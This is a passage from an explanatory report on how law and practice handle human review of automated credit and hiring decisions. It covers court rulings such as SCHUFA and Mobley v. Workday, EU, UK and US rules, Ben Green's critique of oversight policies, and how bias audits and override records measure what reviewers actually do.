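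The same reasoning could extend to recruitment, where employers often buy a ranking from another company. In the earlier example, the recruiter never opened 475 of 500 applications, so the ranking played a determining role for those applicants. But a recruitment software company often handles data on the employer's instructions, while SCHUFA ran its own database. The employer itself would then have to comply with Article 22, which would leave a smaller gap in legal protection.

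### A ruling that depends on how banks behave

In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the SCHUFA judgment but points out that it rests on a factual finding about refusals. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a threshold, but only as information at a bank that weighs it against other evidence. SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how a customer will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers may also use credit scores.

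Genicot suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision, whatever happens to it afterwards. He compares this with the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose consumers' scores and the main factors that lowered them, however lenders use them. His approach would be simpler to apply, but it would cover scores that hardly affect anyone.

Another weakness of the finding about refusals is that it shows only how often banks agreed with a bad score, and they might have refused many of those applicants anyway. Courts rarely have the data to measure a score's influence, so a high refusal rate may be the best evidence they can get. The rate still helps distinguish some cases from others. The American mortgage lenders in the section on credit refused only about 58% of the applicants their software advised against, so it would be harder for a court to find that the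 software's advice determined those results.

### What an applicant can find out

The Court of Justice returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing only about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her creditworthiness too low. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the scoring company had actually applied to her data. A formula would not be enough if she couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it might help to tell her how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

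A company that wants to protect a trade secret must now submit the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

This matters for human review because someone who contests a decision needs to know what to contest. An applicant who learns that an old address lowered her score can send proof of her new address, which gives the reviewer something to check besides the score itself.

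### Drivers whom software suspended

The score in SCHUFA was produced without human involvement. In the best-known employment cases, the company said people had reviewed the software's output, and the parties disputed what those people had done.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that employees in a specialist team had examined the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge they had, and they had not spoken to the drivers before deciding.

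The court reached a similar conclusion about some of Ola's decisions, such as automatic deductions from drivers' pay for rides that the software classified as invalid. Both companies had to give drivers more information about how their systems worked. The main lesson of the Uber ruling for employers is that a company relying on human review needs evidence of what the reviewers looked at and why they reached their decisions, not just a name in a log file.

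The largest penalty so far under Article 22 also concerns Uber. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022, and for telling drivers too little about them. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) traces the case to a complaint by 171 French drivers. The authority found that Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers when they flagged possible fraud. It also found that the systems permanently blocked drivers whose customer ratings stayed too low, with no human involved in the decision.

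Uber told Reuters that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The company also denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία* reports that Uber considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated across Europe in 2021 over low ratings. The appeal may therefore depend on the same question as the 2023 case, which is whether anyone at Uber really considered the driver's situation before the account was closed.

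### The attempt to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Companies can now automate a decision if automation is necessary for a contract, but it is unclear whether it counts as necessary when an employee could decide instead. Under the Commission's text, automation could count as necessary even if a person could have made the decision. A bank could then automate loan refusals much more easily, although applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

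The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have dropped this idea. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, noted that the changes to Article 22 appeared to be gone from the Council's text. In June, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed the GDPR changes still under discussion, and none concerned Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Summaries of that position by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, and in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) cover data breaches, cookies and research but don't mention automated decisions.

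The Council's position would therefore probably leave Article 22 as it is. That position is not yet law, because the European Parliament still has to agree its own and negotiate with the Council. EU leaders want to finish the simplification packages by the end of 2027.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 22 mostly stops applying once a person is meaningfully involved. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, instead assumes that a person will be involved and needs help to do the job well. It classes software as high-risk if employers use it to filter applications or evaluate candidates, or if lenders use it to assess people's creditworthiness. Software that only detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit category.

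The company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on. The employer or lender that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

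Awareness may not achieve much by itself, since Skitka's training reduced only one of the two kinds of automation error. The requirement for support could be more useful if regulators interpret it to include enough time for each file.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. Unlike Article 22, this right doesn't depend on the decision being solely automated, so an employer can't avoid it by showing that a manager made the final choice.

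A system can fall outside the high-risk category if it does not materially influence the outcome, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, as most software that ranks CVs probably does. It might cover a tool that turns a manager's notes into a scoring rubric, even though the rubric can affect who gets an interview.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 29 June the Council gave final approval to amendments to the Act that postpone them (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally don't have to comply until their design changes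 significantly. Many recruiters and loan officers will therefore work for some time with software that the oversight rules don't cover, though Article 22 will still apply.

### Mobley v. Workday

American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. An applicant who suspects that software rejected them unfairly usually has to rely on discrimination law and work out whom to sue.

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, rather than the employers that had rejected him, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday sells a system that many large employers use to handle job applications. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

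Workday replied that it only supplies tools, and that its customers set the criteria and decide whom to hire. SCHUFA made a similar argument about lenders. Mobley answered that federal discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents. He argued that Workday acts as an agent, and can be liable, when employers give it the applicant screening that their own staff would traditionally do.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this claim to go ahead, finding that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She contrasted it with a spreadsheet, which an employer can use to sort applicants but not to judge them. She rejected another theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers.

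The judge also worried about a gap in liability. Suppose a software company secretly designed its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, and if the software company weren't their agent, there might be no one liable for intentional discrimination. The Court of Justice had similarly argued in the SCHUFA case that splitting the work between two companies could leave the applicant without an explanation.

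In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday argued that their situations were too different because each employer used the software differently. She held that they shared a central question, whether Workday's recommendation system put older applicants at a disadvantage. In July 2025 she extended the group to people screened with HiredScore, an AI product that Workday had bought. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated.

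Unlike a claim under Article 22, Mobley's doesn't require that software made the decision alone, because an agent can share a decision with an employer. Evidence that recruiters often chose low-ranked candidates would still help Workday, since it would weaken the link between the ranking and the rejections. If recruiters rarely opened low-ranked applications, Workday would find it harder to argue that its customers had decided to reject them.

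### Definitions in the UK, California and Colorado

Several newer laws define human involvement more explicitly. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't list what a reviewer has to do, but ministers can specify by regulation that particular arrangements do or do not count.

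The UK also now lets companies make significant decisions by automated means for most purposes, unless they use sensitive data. Companies must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A lender whose officers merely confirm scores may therefore be acting lawfully if it admits that the decisions are automated and offers these safeguards.

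California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. From 1 January 2027, a business whose reviewers don't meet all three conditions must, among other things, give people notice and, in many cases, let them opt out.

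California's privacy rules and employment discrimination rules treat human involvement differently. The discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, cover software that makes decisions about workers or only helps people make them. An employer with careful reviewers may therefore fall outside the privacy rules on automated decisions but still be liable for a discriminatory ranking.

As first passed in 2024, Colorado's AI law took the broader approach, covering AI whose output assists in an important decision and could alter the outcome, even if a person makes the final choice. Legislators postponed its effective date from February to June 2026 and worked on a narrower replacement. New York City's audit law, which the next section covers, has its own definition.

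The table applies these tests to two recruiters who use the same software. One clicks to confirm each rejection without opening the file, while the other reads every application and can overrule the ranking.

| Rule | First recruiter | Second recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably applies | Probably does not apply |
| UK law since February 2026 | Probably applies, with safeguards | Probably does not apply |
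| California privacy rules | Apply | Do not apply |
| California employment rules | Apply | Apply |
| Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed | Applies | Applies |

The first three rules depend on what the reviewer does, which is easier to check than how the recommendation affects the reviewer. But the participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues could have met most of California's conditions, and biased recommendations still strongly influenced their choices. A law that excuses an employer because its recruiters read the files would not cover this kind of influence, but Colorado's original test could.

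### Green's objection

All these rules assume that a properly involved person protects people from bad software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that the evidence doesn't support this. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how governments use algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" oversight without defining the term precisely.

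Oversight protects people only if reviewers can spot the software's errors, are free to act on them, do act, and improve the results by doing so. Suppose 100 of the software's 1,000 loan recommendations are wrong. Loan officers notice 50 of the errors, but bank policy bars them from correcting 10, and they let another 15 stand for fear of blame. They correct the remaining 25. If they also overrule 30 recommendations that were right, the bank ends up with 105 mistakes, five more than it would have had without review.

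Reviewers may not be able to spot an algorithm's errors. Green cites studies in which people had trouble judging the quality of algorithms' predictions, and others in which explanations made people trust wrong predictions more. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. Organisations also usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it.

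The reply to Green's argument is that a reviewer can catch a particular error without being more accurate than the software overall. A loan officer may know, for example, that an applicant's employer closed yesterday when the software does not. Staff at the child-welfare hotline in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* caught some miscalculated scores, and evaluators in the loan experiment by Wang and colleagues corrected some of an accurate model's errors. Green's argument is most convincing when the reviewer sees only the information the software has already used.

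**Are they free to act?** Laws can secure this condition most easily. Green accepts that many officials already have the authority to override, but doubts that it helps. As the evidence on quotas and blame showed, however, formal authority is only part of being free to act. A legal duty to give reviewers enough time, or to protect them when a reasonable override goes wrong, would address constraints that a right to override alone does not.

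Green points out that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the software's output. He also notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that a decision is really automated. That encourages organisations to aim for a certain number of overrides, whether or not they are justified. But Zara's managers and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment often overrode their software, so the amount of deference depends on the job and on how the employer arranges it.

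The evidence is mixed on whether human overrides improve results. American judges often overrode risk tools in order to detain people, and several studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In Hoffman and colleagues' study, hiring managers also did worse when they overruled the job test. But the suppliers studied by Costello and colleagues reduced late payments when they had more freedom to adjust the software's advice, and the judge in the Wisconsin trial tended to do better than the tool. Much of this evidence is newer than Green's article or comes from outside government. It weakens the general claim that people can't provide useful oversight, but it doesn't justify a law that assumes they always can.

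### False security and blame

Green's second argument is that if oversight rules make flawed software acceptable as long as a human reviews its output, agencies have less reason to fix the software or stop using it. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support jobseekers received. When critics objected, the service called it just a "second opinion" for its staff.

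Having a human reviewer also makes it easier to shift blame for a system's mistakes. After the Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the officers who handled the case. Green thinks the people who chose and sold the system were more responsible.

A clear legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a risk score used in sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score, which means the score had no influence in that case. That reasoning doesn't cover sentences that a score does change, and courts would have no reason to use scores if they never changed any.

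Green opposes removing people from government decisions and letting algorithms decide. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. The proposal is harder to apply to private lenders and employers, which have no comparable duty to seek public approval, but a regulator could demand the same evidence from them.

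The best general reply to Green is that human involvement has purposes besides accuracy. A rejected borrower can explain a mistaken debt to a person, who can ask questions and may be obliged to answer. The Court of Justice gave weight to this kind of protection in the SCHUFA case, where its argument about the gap concerned access to an explanation, not how well loan officers predict defaults. Green answers that such rights help only people who know about them and have the means to use them, often after the harm has happened, when a review six weeks later does little for someone who has already lost the flat or the job.

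Green also accepts that better design might improve oversight, and calls this an open empirical question. One promising method is to have people record their own view before they see the recommendation, but none of the definitions above requires this. A lender can satisfy California's three conditions by giving officers training, complete files and authority, without testing whether their reviews catch the software's mistakes.

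## Audits: what they measure and what they miss

Most audits test only the software, although an audit could also show whether a company's reviewers catch the software's mistakes. New York City makes employers check hiring tools for bias, and American banks check credit models before and during use. These checks can reveal a lot about the recommendations without showing what recruiters and loan officers do with them.

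### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that use statistics, machine learning or other AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out employers' main duties. Each year, an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool, what the tool assesses and that they can request an alternative process. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

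The main figure in the published summary is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool recommends 40 of 100 applicants in group A and 34 of 100 in group B. Group B's impact ratio is 34% / 40% = 0.85. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so this tool would pass that rule of thumb. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, in National Law Review, reports that under the city's guidance employers don't have to act on the audit results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might then use the figure in a discrimination claim.

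The ratio alone doesn't show whether a difference could be due to chance. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap of six recommendations could easily be due to chance. The same ratio with 5,000 applicants in each group would be strong evidence that the tool favours group A.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Recruiters usually consider only candidates much nearer the top. In the earlier hiring example, the recruiter opened the top 25 of 500 applications, only five of them from women, who made up half the applicants. Suppose 130 of the 250 men and 120 of the 250 women scored above the median. The audit would report a reassuring ratio of 0.92. But 8% of the men and 2% of the women reached the top 25, a ratio of 0.25.

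The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not test for the age discrimination that Derek Mobley and other applicants allege against Workday.

### How human discretion takes a tool outside the law

Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists or replaces" discretion only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several can therefore avoid the audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises that the law doesn't cover employers whose managers play the predominant role in the decision.

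A score's effect on hiring can differ greatly from the weight an employer gives it on paper. Suppose a company counts a software test for 30% of each candidate's total, and an interview and a manager's reading of the CV for 35% each. Because the test has the lowest weight, the company may conclude that it doesn't need an audit. But if the interview and CV marks all fall between 70 and 74 while the test scores range from 30 to 90, the test decides nearly every ranking, because it can separate two candidates by 18 points and the other two marks together can separate them by less than three.

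An employer that uses software for the first screening has a weaker case for exemption. If an application ranks too low for anyone to open it, the employer has relied on the ranking alone for that applicant. But employers make the initial judgment about whether the law covers them, and an employer might argue that its recruiters were free to open any file. State legislators have proposed bills that would close this gap, according to Fisher Phillips. National Law Review's October 2026 survey of new state laws, *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*, lists recent measures in California, Colorado, Connecticut and Delaware, but none in New York.

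### Few published audits and little enforcement

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required audits and candidate notices from 391 employers. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives a similar share, 14 audits among 267 employers, though the two counts may overlap because Cornell researchers worked on both.

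These low figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their managers' discretion exempts them. An outsider can't distinguish either group from employers that ignored the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The published audits may also make hiring software look better than it is. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 has little reason not to post it, while one with a ratio of 0.6 may prefer to stop using the tool, claim the exemption or risk a fine. The average published ratio could therefore be high even if many tools in use would score poorly in an audit.

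In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" after examining the period from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

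The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, some involving the auditor's independence or the data and methods behind the results. Because all 32 companies had published something, neither review provides much evidence about the far larger number of employers that had posted nothing.

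The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised better handling of complaints and closer review of audits, including demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. This is a serious weakness, because an applicant who never received a notice may not know there is anything to complain about.

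Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, describes a larger budget, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The commissioner's early priorities include algorithmic decisions, and the firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The law's test for human discretion hasn't changed. More inspectors could find employers that wrongly claim the exemption, but they couldn't require an audit from those that qualify for it.

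### How banks check credit models

Bank regulators expect more thorough checks than a yearly ratio. In April 2026 the three main federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes checks that normally begin before a bank uses a model. In validation, experts independent enough to challenge the developers examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and compare its predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default and 90 defaulted instead of about 50, the bank may need to recalibrate it.

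Monitoring continues these comparisons after launch, because a model that worked well for one set of customers may fail when the bank enters a new market or the economy changes. The same principles apply to models a bank buys, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, leaving banks to choose suitable controls for them. It would not cover a language model that summarises loan files, even if officers relied on the summaries more than on the credit score.

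The new guidance also doesn't mention overrides. The 2011 version treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that the model might need revision. The new version recommends testing expert judgment when a model's design depends on it, but doesn't recommend testing the judgment of officers who use the model's output.

A bank can produce an override report, which counts overrides by type, reason and officer and compares them with later repayments. Suppose officers approved 200 applicants who scored below the cutoff, 120 because they were existing customers and 80 because an illness explained their missed payments. The model predicted that 30% of each group would default, or 36 existing customers and 24 of the others. In fact, 40 existing customers and 10 of the others defaulted. The officers were probably right about illness, but being an existing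 customer didn't make someone a safer borrower than the score suggested. A report that gave only the total, 50 defaults instead of 60, would hide this difference.

### Fair-lending checks after the 2026 rule change

Override records can also reveal unequal treatment. Suppose officers approve 30 of 100 white applicants who scored just below the cutoff, but only 15 of 100 Black applicants with similar scores and finances. A test of the credit model would not detect this, because the difference arises after the model scores the applicants. Fair-lending examiners can look for it by comparing a bank's decisions on similar applicants.

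Treating applicants differently because of race is disparate treatment. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule, such as a minimum savings requirement, excludes one group more often without adequate justification. American credit regulation had recognised both since the 1970s. The NCLC, a consumer law organisation, traces the wording on disparate impact, known as the "effects test", to 1977.

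In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The agency's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, presents the change as clarifying what the Act requires. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that the regulation now prohibits neutral criteria only if they stand in for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage a group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes the rule as one of several recent federal moves to reduce fair-lending supervision and enforcement.

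The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and still applied in early December, although two lawsuits challenge it. Fair-housing groups and two companies filed the first in Washington in May, but didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments in that case will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The challengers argue that the CFPB has reversed decades of settled interpretation. The agency replies that the Act never mentions effects, and it told the Washington court that the objections are mostly policy disagreements, according to Perera (2026), in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*.

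The change gives lenders less legal reason to measure whom their models and rules exclude. In the mortgage study by Bhutta and colleagues, differences in recorded finances explained most of the gap in refusals between Black and white applicants, and the effects test allowed people to question gaps of that kind. Evidence that officers grant exceptions unequally to similar applicants still matters, because it may point to disparate treatment. Mortgage lenders must also follow the Fair Housing Act, which covers disparate impact under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling.

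Employment law differs from credit law here. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) notes that federal law still makes employers liable for disparate impact, whether a person or a machine decides. But a presidential order of April 2025 made such cases a low priority for federal agencies, so applicants may have to rely more on their own lawsuits and on state law. New York State added disparate impact to its human rights law in December 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). An employer in New York City may therefore face a claim under state law even if city law lets it ignore a bad audit.

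### When reviewers change the result

The tool in the earlier example had an impact ratio of 0.85. Suppose reviewers then drop two of the people it recommended from group A and eight from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | – |
| Recommended by the tool | 40 | 34 | 0.85 |
| Kept by reviewers | 38 | 26 | 0.68 |

The reviewers kept 95% of the recommended applicants from group A and 76% of those from group B, which is a ratio of 0.80. Multiplying the tool's ratio by the reviewers' ratio gives the result for the whole process:

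0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

The employer could truthfully publish a ratio of 0.85 while its hiring process produced a ratio of 0.68. If reviewers had instead dropped eight people from group A and two from group B, 32 would remain in each group and the final ratio would be 1, but the audited ratio would still be 0.85.

Human reviewers can make outcomes more or less balanced than the software's recommendations. At the Danish job site Jobindex, recruiters contacted a more balanced mix of women and men than they would have by following the software's top recommendations, so an audit of the software alone would have made the process look worse than it was.

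Multiplying the ratios works only if reviewers choose solely from the people the tool recommended. If they can also choose applicants the tool rejected, the auditor has to count final decisions for everyone. A low final ratio gives the employer a reason to look at the ten people the reviewers dropped, but it doesn't prove that the reviewers were unfair, because they may have found relevant differences between the applicants.

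### A fairer tool can lead to less fair decisions

The reviewers in that example might have behaved the same way with any tool. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that changing the tool can also change how much a reviewer's own bias affects the outcome, so a change that makes the tool look fairer in an audit can make the final decisions less fair.

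In one model, a reviewer estimating people's ability starts with a belief about the average difference between two groups, then updates that belief after seeing a tool's prediction. One version of the tool ignores group membership, so it gives otherwise identical people the same prediction. Another makes separate predictions for each group.

Suppose otherwise similar applicants from group A score 61 on average and those from group B score 59. A manager wrongly believes that the averages are 65 and 55. The tool that ignores groups predicts 60 for everyone. That matches the manager's overall average, so the manager learns nothing about the difference between the groups and still estimates 65 and 55.

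The other tool predicts 61 for group A and 59 for group B. If the manager gives the prediction three-quarters of the weight and the earlier belief one-quarter, the new estimates are:

group A: 0.75 × 61 + 0.25 × 65 = 62

group B: 0.75 × 59 + 0.25 × 55 = 58

| Difference between the groups | Tool alone | Manager using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool ignores groups | 0 points | 10 points |
| Tool predicts separately for each group | 2 points | 4 points |

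An auditor who tested only the tools would prefer the one that ignores groups, but that tool leads to a larger difference between groups in the manager's decisions and makes the manager's estimates less accurate. Gillis and colleagues prove that this reversal happens more generally when the reviewer overestimates the difference between groups and the tool has learned from enough data. The reversal may not happen if the reviewer is too sure of that belief to change it. A reviewer who underestimates a real difference would make less equal decisions after seeing separate predictions for each group.

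They also tested the idea on 1,241 people recruited online, who guessed how well others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with an average score for similar people. For some participants this average combined men and women, while for others it covered only the test-taker's gender. Women had done slightly better overall, but participants who saw combined averages predicted higher scores for men. Among those who saw separate averages, the predicted gender gap was indistinguishable from zero.

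When Gillis and colleagues compared men and women with the same mix of ages and education, participants who saw combined averages rated them about equally, so the explanation is more complicated than prejudice against women. Participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to maths scores for each gender. In this balanced comparison, separate averages widened the gap in ratings, in women's favour, but brought it closer to the true gap. The results are preliminary and come from a simple guessing task.

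This means auditors can't predict the fairness of final decisions from the tool's outputs alone. It doesn't mean employers and lenders should put gender or race into their tools, which discrimination law often forbids. Gillis discusses the policy problem in ECGI's *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”*, an article on a corporate governance blog. Canada's rules for federal agencies, for instance, require a person to make the final decision in high-impact cases, but the required bias test covers only the automated system. She argues that if the law requires a human decision, regulators should monitor the decisions that people and software make together.

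### The records a full audit needs

To audit the whole process, a company needs records of every applicant, including those whose files nobody opened. The table lists the most useful records.

| Record | What an auditor can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, and whether the reviewer saw it | How the tool treated each group | Software updates can make old and new scores hard to compare |
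| Final decision | How reviewers changed the tool's results | Agreement doesn't show who really decided |
| Time spent on the file | Whether the reviewer could have read it | A file can be open on a screen while nobody reads it |
| Reason for an override | Which kinds of knowledge improve decisions | Busy reviewers may choose the easiest reason on the menu |
| Later outcome | Whether the decision was right | Usually missing for people the company rejected |

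Records of agreement rates and review times are most useful together. Suppose reviewers agree with 95% of "reject" recommendations for both groups, but spend a median of 90 seconds on group A's files and 15 on group B's. The agreement rates are equal, but the review times suggest that reviewers are less likely to notice mistakes in group B's files. The auditor could then read a sample of the files reviewed in about 15 seconds to check for evidence against the recommendation.

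The auditor also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Employers can ask, but some applicants won't answer. American lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages and a few other purposes, so analysts often estimate it from names and addresses. Mistakes in these estimates can hide a real difference between groups or distort its size.

Even complete records don't measure influence, which takes test cases in which only the recommendation changes (discussed in the section on design).

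### The missing outcomes of rejected people

Because rejected applicants never do the job and refused borrowers never get the loan, a company can rarely check whether it was right to turn them down. A process can therefore look fair on the outcomes the company can see and still turn away far more good applicants from one group.

Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of two groups. It accepts 60 from group A and 40 from group B, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay. The bank doesn't have the information in the last two rows of the table.

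| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60 | 40 |
| Accepted and repaid | 54 | 36 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 10 | 40 |
| Share of all good borrowers accepted | 84% | 47% |

An auditor who looked only at repayment would find no difference between the groups. If only two of the refused applicants in group B would have repaid, the bank would have accepted 95% of that group's good borrowers, but its records would be the same.

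Auditors can recover some of the missing outcomes. Hoffman and colleagues studied applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. A lender can check whether people it refused borrowed elsewhere and repaid. However, the other lender may have offered different terms, and the people who found another loan may have been safer borrowers than those who didn't.

Differences between reviewers can also help an auditor if a company assigns files at random. Suppose one officer accepts 60% of applications and another accepts 70%. Because their files are similar on average, the lenient officer's results give some idea of what would have happened if the stricter officer had accepted more people. But the auditor learns little about applicants both officers would refuse, and nothing about those the software removed before either officer saw them. To learn about those applicants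 directly, the company would have to accept a few of them at random. A bank might do this with small loans, but an employer is less likely to hire people it expects to fail.

### The case for testing the tool alone

Auditing the tool is much cheaper than auditing the whole process because the auditor needs only the tool's outputs and each applicant's demographic group. The auditor can also finish before a company uses the tool on real applicants, while an audit of final decisions may have to wait months for enough decisions and years for their outcomes. Reviewers may also work differently when they know someone is timing them.

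Tests of tools are also easier to compare than employers' final decisions. If an auditor runs the same 10,000 applications through two products, any difference in the results comes from the products. Two employers' decisions could differ because of their vacancies, applicants, managers or workloads. Buyers therefore learn more about a product from a common test than from another employer's hiring record, though they still need to test it on applicants like their own.

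Separate tests also help a company find the source of a problem. An employer that knew only its final ratio of 0.68 might replace the software, even though the reviewers contributed more to the disparity than the tool did. If reviewers mostly follow the recommendations, as Wilson and colleagues' participants did, removing bias from the tool could prevent much of the harm.

Tool audits matter most for applicants whom no person reviews. In the example with 500 applicants, the ranking alone decided the outcome for the 475 whose files the recruiter never opened. To test those rejections for bias, an auditor needs the ranking, the applicants' groups and the actual cutoff of 25, but no information about the recruiter.

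## Designs that keep review effective

If an audit shows that reviewers are letting the software's mistakes through, the company can change how they work or which cases they get. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists four conditions for effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Reviewers need a way to override the system, enough information to judge its output, real freedom to disagree with it, and intentions that suit the job, such as wanting decisions to be fair.

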